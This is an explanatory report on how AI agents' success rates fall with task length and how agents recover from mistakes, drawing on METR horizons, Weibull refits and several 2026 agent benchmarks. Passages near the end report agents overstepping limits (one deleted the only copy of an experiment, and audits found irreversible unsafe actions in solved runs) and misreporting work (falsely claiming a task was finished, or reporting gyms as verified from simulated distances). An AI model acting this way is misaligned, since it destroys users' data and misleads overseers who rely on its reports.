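A better model doesn't necessarily correct a larger share of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7%. The researchers hypothesized that a strong model's remaining errors lie deeper in its reasoning. Even so, about 5% of the strongest model's answers were wrong and uncorrected, compared with about 25% of GPT-3.5's.

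Errors can also be correlated because some tasks are harder than others, and this raises average success above what multiplication predicts. In the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, the agent completed 45% of 100-step tasks, although multiplying its average per-step success rate over 100 steps gives 0.6%. Almost all of those successes came from easy tasks, so the higher average doesn't help someone who has only hard ones.

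Both kinds of correlation can occur in one benchmark. Differences between tasks make average success fall more slowly with length, and a hazard rate that rises within each run makes it fall faster. If these effects roughly cancel, average success can look exponential even though no single task has a constant hazard rate. To tell whether p falls during a run, researchers have to change a task's length without changing its difficulty, as Sinha and colleagues did by adding words to the same sum.

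## Does success fall exponentially with task length?

Most of the argument about the shape of the curve relies on METR's data, which don't isolate length in this way because the long tasks are different tasks from the short ones. In May 2025 Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that success in these data falls exponentially with task length. He withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after another analyst found that the hazard rate fell with length for every agent. Averaged over many tasks, success does seem to fall more slowly than an exponential. But METR's data can't show whether an agent's hazard rate falls as it works through a single task, which is a separate question.

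### How METR measures success by length

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single-step questions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software, security and reasoning tasks that take a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven were machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, questions that take under a minute test knowledge but don't require agency.

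To time the tasks, METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average. The current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. On the tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that experts set the length of 29% of these because METR had too few valid timings.

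Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a log-logistic curve for each agent:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

The odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) equal (t/h)^b, where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. Every doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR reports an average slope for its own task suite that corresponds to a factor of about 1.8.

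### Ord's half-life

Ord's essay for Forethought proposed a simpler curve with a constant hazard rate:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

This curve has one parameter, the agent's half-life h. Ord drew it over METR's charts for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, better for some agents and worse for others. He argued that the simpler curve should be the default when the fits are similar. He presented the result as suggestive and called for a formal statistical comparison.

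Ord also checked the prediction that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough, given the noise in the estimates.

METR's average slope allows a stricter test. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the odds of failure grow by a factor of 1 + 1/S, where S is the success rate before doubling. That factor is at least 2, and it is 3 when S is 50%. In METR's fits, the average factor is only about 1.8 at every length, so success falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard rate, at least on average across the agents METR had tested.

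### Hamilton's extra parameter

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, the standard next step up from the exponential in survival analysis:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape parameter k controls how the hazard rate changes with length. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant when k is 1, and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about 24% each time the length doubles. If k is above 1, it rises.

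Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. The leading models had values from about 0.6 to 0.9, and Ord describes the values overall as clustering around 0.6. For the human professionals k was about 0.37, so their hazard rate falls faster still. This matches METR's human data, in which the success rate was still above 20% at 12 hours. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours gives 22%. A constant hazard rate would give 0.4%, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. (Ord's 2025 essay gives about 6%, but that is the figure for six hours.)

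Ord accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

That agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. METR warns in its paper that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, because all the models attempt the same tasks and those tasks vary widely in difficulty at any given length. A quirk in the choice of tasks could lower k for all the models at once, so their k values below 1 are not independent findings.

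### What each curve predicts

The table compares the three curves at multiples of the 50% horizon. The log-logistic column uses METR's average slope. The last column shows the human value of k, measured against people's own 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, average slope | Weibull, k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
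| A quarter | 84% | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 14% | 22% |

An agent with a falling hazard rate succeeds more often than Ord's exponential predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and less often on shorter ones, so a low k is only partly good news. With the same 50% horizon as the agent, the person in the last column completes far more of the very long tasks but fails more of the short ones.

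The Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by at most about three percentage points between a quarter of the horizon and four times the horizon. Ord reports that the log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but he slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. The curves' predictions differ much more for very high success rates, such as 99%, where METR has too little data to choose between them.

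METR's curve also implies a falling hazard rate. At its average slope, the success rate on very long tasks falls by a little under half each time the length doubles. With a constant hazard rate, each doubling would square the success rate. Anyone who used METR's published curves before 2026 was already assuming that success on long tasks declines more slowly than exponentially.

### Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons

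The ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is a quick check on the shape of its success curve. For a Weibull curve the ratio is 0.32^(1/k), so a lower k puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one. The last column shows the k that would produce each ratio.

| | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Matching k |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.82 |
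| Claude Mythos Preview | at most 0.19 | at most 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The ratio for Mythos Preview is an upper limit because METR could only say that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The ratios in METR's 2025 paper also fall below 0.32, since the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

Each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from one fitted curve, so the ratio between them is another measure of that curve's slope. The slope depends on how often the model fails short tasks and how often it passes the few long ones. Passing two or three more of the longest tasks can flatten the curve enough to lengthen the 50% horizon considerably while barely changing the 80% horizon.

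Opus 4.5 shows how unreliable this can be. Because it had a long 50% horizon and an average 80% horizon, Ord expected Hamilton's analysis to give it a k close to the human value. Instead, its k was similar to other agents' and its λ was similar to humans'. Ord was puzzled and suggested that the data for any individual model are too noisy.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of 26 AI systems supports that explanation. METR's method estimates a separate slope for each system, but a version with one shared slope predicted held-out results better on all but one of 12 measures. A shared slope gives every system the same ratio between its two horizons, about 0.2 at METR's average slope. Much of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 and Opus 4.5's 0.09 may therefore be noise, so it does not show that newer models have a different kind of curve.

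### Other reasons for a k below 1

Ord describes the hazard rate as declining during a task, but METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. Fitting a survival curve to these data assumes that an agent ten minutes into a one-hour task has faced the same risk as one that has just finished a ten-minute task. If the start of a long task is harder or easier than a whole short task, k measures a difference between tasks rather than a change during a run. The mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier can also push k below 1.

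Very short questions could have a large effect on k. Suppose an agent gets 2% of ten-second questions wrong, perhaps because it doesn't know a file extension, and completes half of its one-hour tasks. An hour contains 360 ten-second stretches, so if the hazard rate on the short questions stayed constant, the agent would complete only 0.98³⁶⁰, or 0.07%, of the one-hour tasks. The Weibull curve that passes through both points has a k of 0.60. An agent could therefore have Hamilton's typical value of k just because some quick questions require facts it doesn't know.

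METR noticed a related problem in its own charts, where success rates jump between questions that take under a minute and longer tasks. The two groups come from different collections and test different things, so a single curve through both will reflect those differences as well as task length.

Errors in the timings also lower k. An agent with a constant hazard rate and a half-life of one hour would pass 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If half of the tasks at each labelled length really took half as long as the label, and the other half took twice as long, the agent would pass 81% of the tasks labelled 15 minutes and 13% of those labelled four hours. A Weibull curve through the 81% and 13% points has a k of about 0.83, although the true value is 1. METR's timings have errors of this kind, since many come from only a few people or from an expert's judgement. METR also found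 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If that gap were the same for every task, it would only rescale the curve, but a gap that varies from task to task flattens it.

Nguyen and Fithian found a pattern that none of the three curves can produce. They replaced the straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve. The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. This means 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, whereas with a constant hazard rate, an agent that passed 90% of two-minute tasks would pass only 21% of 30-minute ones. It is therefore much easier to lengthen an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

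The flat stretch could be a peculiarity of the tasks METR chose. Even so, the fitted k and b summarise an uneven relation, so their exact values deserve less weight than their direction.

### Ten open models and 396 tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reach the opposite conclusion, that agents do worse on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 99 in each of four bands of estimated human time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs, totaling 23,392 runs. The results below are for the simpler design, which had no added memory.

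| Human time | Mean success of the ten models | Highest mean that a constant hazard rate per human minute allows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | (starting point) |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 76% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 36% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 9% |

Khanal and colleagues treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as about four times as long as the shortest ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so they predict it would pass 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones. It passed 22.2%, and they conclude that errors build up faster than the formula predicts.

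In human time, however, the longer tasks take at least 30 minutes and the short ones at most five, so the longer tasks are at least six times as long. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate would then be at most 0.758⁶, or 19%, and Qwen3 30B did slightly better than that. The last column of the table averages the limits calculated the same way for each model. All ten models beat their limits in the 30-to-120-minute band, and the mean success rate on the longest tasks was almost six times what a constant hazard rate allows.

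The factor of four is easier to defend if task length is measured in agent actions. In the paper's software examples, a successful run takes 4 to 6 actions on a short task and 15 to 25 on a long one. Even with this factor, eight of the ten models did better than the formula predicts on the 30-to-120-minute tasks. The exceptions were Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air, and GLM-4.5 Air fell short by only about two percentage points.

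Their other example is Mistral Nemo, which passed 53.5% of the shortest tasks and 12.1% of those in the 5-to-30-minute band. They treat tasks in the second band as twice as long, which gives a predicted success rate of 28.6%. The shortfall disappears here too if those tasks take people more than about 3.4 times as long. That is plausible, because typical lengths might be 3 minutes in the first band and 12 in the second, but the paper doesn't report the average task length in each band.

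Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed shortfall to errors that make later errors more likely. As evidence, they report that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But they divided every task into three to six subtasks regardless of length, so the first subtask of a two-hour task is much larger than that of a five-minute one. The failure rate on the first subtask would therefore rise with task length even if errors were independent.

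They also claim to prove that positively correlated errors make an error-free run less likely than independent errors would. The earlier outage example contradicts this. Its 20 calls have perfectly correlated failures, yet 95% of runs have no failed call, while their formula gives a chance of at most 0.004%.

The results by type of task suggest why the mean stops falling. Khanal and colleagues score partial success as the weighted share of subtasks completed. Between the shortest and longest task bands, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 agent actions, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks of the same human length, because an agent can load a whole file in one action while a person has to read every page.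 The number of agent steps therefore grows with human task time at different rates in different kinds of work.

### Breaking points in different domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They lengthened short tasks, either by inserting necessary extra steps or by joining several independent tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, on web browsing, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms, and collected more than 3,100 runs.

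They report that success in each domain held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. Success on web tasks collapsed after very little lengthening, operating-system and database tasks held up for longer, and robot tasks deteriorated almost at once. They conclude that the length at which agents break depends on the model and the domain.

They print exact success rates for the robot arms at four increasing lengths:

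- GPT-5 variants: 93%, 41%, 26% and 7%
- Claude: 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%

If each longer version had added another subtask as hard as the first, the GPT-5 figures would have been about 93%, 86%, 79% and 74%. The actual decline was much faster, although the results varied considerably between runs.

Two features of the robot tests help explain why success fell so quickly. The model wrote its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not see a dropped cube and try again. Longer tasks also introduced mistakes that were impossible in short ones. In one run, the arm went to pick up a second cube while still holding the first, an error that could not be included in a success rate measured on single cubes.

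Exponential curves, and Weibull curves with k below 1, fall fastest at the beginning, so they also don't fit a steady period followed by a collapse. Taken at face value, the results imply a hazard rate that rises with length, the opposite of what Hamilton found in METR's data.

Part of the conflict may come from how the two groups chose their tasks. For the web and operating-system tests, the researchers started only with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time in a baseline run. This removes most of the hard tasks, which agents fail early in METR's data, making the average hazard rate fall. It also biases the comparison against long tasks, because the steps that the researchers inserted afterwards had not passed the same screening. They also plot success against the number of subtasks, not the number of actions. If each added subtask requires more actions than the last, for instance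 because the agent has to check that it hasn't disturbed its earlier work, a constant error rate per action could make success appear to collapse.

### Tasks whose length hardly matters

None of these curves fits the benchmarks that METR left out of its 2025 comparison because length predicted success too weakly. On one of them, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. With a constant hazard rate per minute of video, the second figure would be at most 5%. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video takes about the same number of basic steps as one about a short video.

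METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 video questions whose creators had marked the segments a viewer needs to watch. Even the length of those segments made almost no difference to its success rate. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, which surprised METR because the jobs resembled the software tasks in its own suite.

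The time people need for a task predicted failure better than video length or price did, but this can change as models improve. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, human time was a strong predictor of failure for GPT-4 Turbo but only a weak one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model. Once a model can answer most of the questions, its remaining errors may have other causes, such as gaps in its knowledge or mistakes in the answer key.

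When human time does strongly predict success, METR thinks the reason may be that longer tasks have more steps, all of which the agent must get right. METR credits Ord with the same observation and notes that it would imply an exponential curve, not the log-logistic one METR uses. Although a weak relation between length and success rules out this explanation for a benchmark, a strong one doesn't confirm it, because long tasks may also be harder for other reasons. Curve fitting can't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. In METR's suite, for example, the three-second tasks are questions about file names, while one of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading program thirtyfold.

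### Experiments that could separate the curves

Testing agents on more tasks well beyond the 50% horizon would be enough if the aim is only to find which curve describes average success. At four times the horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts 6% success and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 20%. About 35 independent tasks, each attempted once, would usually be enough to distinguish the two if the horizon were known exactly. Distinguishing the Weibull from the log-logistic at eight times the horizon, where they predict 9% and 14%, would take about 265 tasks.

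The amount of human work needed depends on the agent. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, eight times the horizon is 128 hours of skilled work per task, so timing one person on each of 265 such tasks would take about 34,000 hours. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the same experiment would take about 2,100 hours, less than METR spent on its original suite. Studying the shape of the curve therefore takes much less work with older, weaker agents, although newer agents might follow a different curve.

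To test whether the hazard rate changes during a run, researchers could have an agent attempt chains of one, two, four and eight tasks, all of which take people the same time and are equally hard for agents. The agent would pass a chain only if it got every task right. The table shows the predictions for an agent that passes 80% of single tasks. In the first column of results, all the chains are equally hard. In the second, half the chains consist of easy tasks (99% success each) and half of hard ones (61%).

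| Tasks in the chain | All chains equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 41% | 55% |
| 8 | 17% | 47% |

The hazard rate within each chain is constant in both cases, yet the second column falls far more slowly. Repeated attempts at the same chain would show whether the hazard rate changes within it. If the agent completes a particular four-task chain 60% of the time, a constant hazard rate predicts 36% for an eight-task chain of the same kind. A clearly higher success rate would mean that the agent becomes more reliable as it goes on, and a clearly lower one would mean that it becomes less reliable. Researchers should also shuffle the order of the tasks, so that the last position in a chain isn't harder than the first, and record which task the agent failed.

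Chains of separate tasks would show whether an agent performs worse as a run gets longer, but they would leave out some of what makes long projects difficult. In a real project, a decision made in the first hour limits what the agent can do in the tenth. Researchers could include this by making each task depend on the result of the previous one. They could then run a second version that starts every task from a correct state, as suggested earlier for subtasks. If success held up in the second version but not the first, the cause would be the agent's own earlier mistakes.

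## What happens after an agent's first mistake

Researchers can also study agents' mistakes by reading their runs step by step. Contrary to the exponential model, agents in one collection of 2,518 runs often solved a task after making a mistake, and often failed without making any single mistake that annotators could point to.

### Labelling the steps

Rahman and colleagues collected 1,851 runs on command-line tasks from TerminalBench, 565 on software repair from SWE-bench and 102 on biological data analysis from BixBench. They call the command-line tasks "computer use", although the agents type commands and don't use a mouse. The agents in the two larger groups ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

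Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had an agreement score of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it occurred in, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the software and computer-use runs, the team also checked existing labels that mark every step as correct or wrong.

About 1,120 runs contained a first mistake, and the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent's written reasoning never acknowledged the error. In 72.6%, the agent carried on with new actions or declared the task finished. The agent never acknowledged the error, carried on and failed the task in only 13.7% of the runs.

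Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. An invalid command often results from a bad plan several steps earlier. Language models classified the mistakes, and two of the models agreed only moderately on the broad categories.

Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings "directional" because the samples are small. Their paper is also missing some analyses, and some of its counts conflict. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 600 software runs, but the collection they say they selected it from has only 565. The figures below are therefore approximate.

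### The formula against the labelled runs

After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% of the time in computer use. Runs averaged 28 steps in software and 33 in computer use. If those error rates held at every step, 43% of software runs (0.97²⁸) and 17% of computer-use runs (0.947³³) would contain no mistakes. Under the exponential model, these would also be the success rates.

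The table compares these predictions with the labelled runs. The figures marked "about" follow from percentages in the paper.

| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of runs without a mistake | 43% | 17% |
| Actual share of runs without a mistake | 54% | 55% |
| Runs that solved the task | about 75% | about 36% |
| Runs with a mistake that solved the task | 72% | 19% |
| Runs without a mistake that solved the task | about 76% | about 50% |

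More runs were free of mistakes than the formula predicts, especially in computer use. This is partly because the 5.3% error rate includes steps taken after an earlier mistake. Computer-use runs with any wrong steps have about three separate stretches of them, but the first is enough to stop a run from being mistake-free. Differences in length and difficulty between runs also raise the share without mistakes.

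But even the actual share of runs without a mistake is a poor guide to success. Software agents and computer-use agents had almost the same share, yet software agents solved about twice as many tasks. Their success rate exceeded their share of mistake-free runs because they usually recovered, and a mistake barely lowered their chance of success. Computer-use agents did worse because half of their mistake-free runs failed anyway.

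Across all three fields, 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues think these failures built up through several weak decisions. Annotators may also have missed some mistakes, and some agents may have taken sensible steps without finishing the task. Whatever the cause, a hazard rate based on first mistakes leaves out a large share of failures.

### Wrong steps in clusters

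After a wrong step, the next step was wrong 40.4% of the time in software tasks and 58.1% of the time in computer-use tasks, about 14 and 11 times the rates after a correct step. Rahman and colleagues conclude that an uncorrected mistake spreads through the rest of the run.

Some of the clustering comes from differences between runs. About half of the runs have no wrong steps, so every wrong step comes from the other half. Even if wrong steps fell at random within that half, a step would be roughly two and a half times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The measured ratios are much higher, so wrong steps also cluster within runs. One mistake may cause the next, or some stretches of a task may be harder than others. Records of natural runs can't separate these explanations, but the experiments that planted wrong answers in a model's history could.

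At these rates, clusters of wrong steps are short, lasting 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in computer use. If each step depended only on the one before, the share of wrong steps would soon level off at about 5% in software and 11% in computer use, close to the actual shares of 4.3% and 10.9%. In failed runs, mistakes do increase from the first third of the run to the last, but this is partly because every step before the first mistake is correct by definition.

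A run can still fail after the agent returns to correct steps. About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct. An agent can work carefully from a false assumption, so that each step looks reasonable given what it believed. In the three-state model, the labels on individual steps aren't enough to tell whether a run is clean or still contaminated.

### Why software agents recover more often

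Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved 72% of those tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When a software agent breaks something, a failing test or an error message reveals the fault, and a passing test later confirms the repair. Agents working in a terminal also get error messages but often have no equivalent of the passing test, so an agent that sets up a server incorrectly may see that something is wrong without being able to tell whether its fix worked.

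This explanation fits the port of Bun, where the compiler and the test suite found errors that the agents had missed. But the study didn't vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. Computer-use agents solved fewer tasks even when they made no mistakes, which suggests that their tasks were harder or their scoring stricter. A better experiment would give agents the same software tasks with and without the test results. If feedback is the main cause, recovery should fall sharply when the results are hidden.

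Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern of failure under all four agent frameworks they examined. (A framework is the software that gives a model its tools and records its actions.) They conclude that recovery depends on the task and its feedback rather than the framework. But the frameworks ran different sets of tasks, so this comparison is also indirect.

Feedback helps an agent only with the mistakes it covers. An audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible, destructive action; the count is a range because the two language models that judged the runs disagreed. In one solved run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. That run would count as a success under both the exponential model and the benchmark.

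### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that models asked to review their own answers without outside feedback generally failed to improve them. It tested that year's models on reasoning questions, so its results don't establish what current agents do with tools.

Newer evidence suggests that unaided self-correction is possible but uncommon. Li and Cai (2026) report in *ReflectPO* that models tested on ReflecTool-Bench were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents caught about one in seven of the mistakes that produced no visible error. Li and Cai also describe an agent that did correct itself. It had to set a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan, and it converted the amount to $2,857.14 but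 entered 20,000, which the tool accepted without an error. The agent then noticed from its own earlier results that the limit should have been in dollars, and corrected it.

Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether an agent recovered. Software agents solved 76% of tasks whether or not they noticed their first mistake. Computer-use agents solved 18% when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't.

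An agent can notice a problem without fixing it, as happened in some of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues at Villanova University studied. The runs came from teams of cooperating agents, which mostly answered research questions. The error that eventually caused a run to fail typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, assigned to check some gyms' locations, remarked that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

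An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34. No response fully removed the error, though four removed part of it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show that agents never recover. If agents made a serious mistake in 1,000 runs and repaired it in 900, a sample of only the 100 failed runs would contain no successful repairs of the fatal error.

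The study offers slight evidence of such missing repairs. In 11 of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Wang and colleagues' method placed the origin of the failure at a later step. In most of the 11, the marked step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error caused the failure.

Claude, a language model, annotated all the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well human annotators would agree with it. The origin it chose was within one step of the human-marked mistake in 59% of the 88 runs. Judgements such as whether an agent should have recognised evidence against its belief may be harder to reproduce.

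### Resuming a run that has gone wrong

Two recent benchmarks test recovery directly by placing agents in a state that contains an error. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses long tasks that require several desktop programs. In one, an agent had to place the user's usual order with the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the error became visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. Across 619 failed runs, the median delay between a mistake and its first clear sign was 17 steps.

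Hu and colleagues restored the computer to its state at the mistake or up to 25 steps later. They gave the same agent the run's history and let it take up to 100 more steps, without telling it anything was wrong. Each agent made three attempts from each state. The ranges in the table cover six starting points after the mistake.

| Agent | Tasks solved from a clean start | Runs in which the agent noticed the error | States from which the agent completed the task |
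|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85% | 16–32% | 19–26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 19–44% | 0–8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 67% | 8–19% | 7–23% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18% | 22–33% | 2–6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9% | 14–26% | 0–1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5% | 14–26% | 0–1% |

The first and last columns both count a task as completed if any of the three attempts succeeded, so a single attempt would succeed less often. Noticing the error helped only slightly here too. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't.

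These figures probably understate how well agents recover in ordinary use. Every test state comes from a run the agent had already failed, and Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest decisive action that the agent did not undo, so the test excludes mistakes that agents fixed themselves. The test tasks are also harder than those in the clean-start column, since each typically combines three of them. To measure the effect of the error itself, researchers would also need to run the agents on the combined tasks from the beginning.

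The samples for the best agents may also be small. Claude Opus 4.8's non-zero completion rates of 4.5%, 5.3% and 7.7% are consistent with one success in 22, 19 and 13 states respectively, so differences between its results at different starting points may mean little.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, selected their tasks in the opposite way, by replaying each successful run several times and keeping only those that succeeded every time. They then took the computer off course partway through each run and let an agent take over. The agent counted as having recovered if it restored the earlier state, which the researchers tested by replaying the rest of the original run. This test catches hidden changes, such as an altered settings file, that a screenshot might not show.

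Agents rarely tried to go back unless told to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. When the researchers gave agents the target state and told them to return to it, the success rate rose by 17.86 percentage points on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have some ability to recover but don't use it. They suggest that training only on runs that move forwards may weaken that ability.

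However, an agent can recover from a mistake without going back to an earlier state. If it types the wrong date into a form, it can correct the date and continue, and in this test that might not count as restoring the earlier state. The low unprompted figures measure only how often agents retrace their steps.

Better recovery also made a small difference to success rates on complete tasks. With explicit recovery, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate went from 70.3% to 71.8%, a change within the variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Sometimes an agent went back to the wrong state and then acted as if it had reached the right one. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu, but the agent scrolled as if the menu were still open.

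### What counts as a mistake

These studies define recovery differently and choose runs in different ways, so their recovery rates can't be averaged or used interchangeably as the repair rate r.

| Study | Runs in the sample | What counts as recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Solved and failed runs with a first mistake | The agent solves the task | 30.5% |
| Li and Cai | All runs of one small model | The agent corrects every error in the run | 14.2% |
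| Wang and colleagues | Failed runs only | The agent fully removes the error | 0 of 95 |
| Hu and colleagues | Failed runs, resumed after the mistake | The agent completes the task in at least one of three attempts | 0–25.5% |
| Bang and colleagues | Successful runs, pushed off course | The agent restores the earlier state | Under 1% for EvoCUA-32B without prompting |

The definition of an error matters just as much. Li and Cai used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to look for errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tests of tool use. By its labels, 83.7% of runs contained at least one error, and the agent later corrected 18.7% of the wrong steps. On τ²-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, 96% of runs contained errors, and the agent corrected all of them in only 3.4% of those runs. By this count, about 7% of the τ²-bench runs ended without an uncorrected error.

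But Qwen3-8B scored 33.6% on τ²-bench. If the two sets of runs are comparable, at least a quarter of all runs succeeded despite an error that the judge considered uncorrected. Many of these errors must have been harmless, or the benchmark's scoring overlooked them. Counting harmless errors makes the estimate of p too low.

Researchers also differ on whether to count the steps after a mistake as wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. Under their rule, every later step that depends on a mistake counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. Rahman and colleagues instead judge each step on the evidence the agent had at the time.

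Suppose an agent adopts a false belief at step 5 of a 20-step run and then works sensibly from that belief to the end. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, 16 of the 20 steps are wrong, an error rate of 80%. If the annotators count only the original mistake, the error rate is 5%. With these rates, the formula gives a 20-step success rate of practically zero in the first case and 36% in the second. Under the rule, a wrong step is also almost certain to be followed by another, so errors would cluster strongly even if agents made no new mistakes after the first.

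In Fan and colleagues' data, between 32% and 65% of the steps in failed runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Successful runs also contained wrong steps, which made up between 4% and 14% of their steps. The smallest model succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to go wrong. An agent can therefore have a low error rate per step because it attempts little.

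Some failures involve no mistake by an agent. In 26 of 58 runs from one part of the data that Wang and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labels still attributed each failure to an agent. The risk of such interruptions probably grows with the number of requests, but a better model wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

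### Training recovery and choosing between attempts

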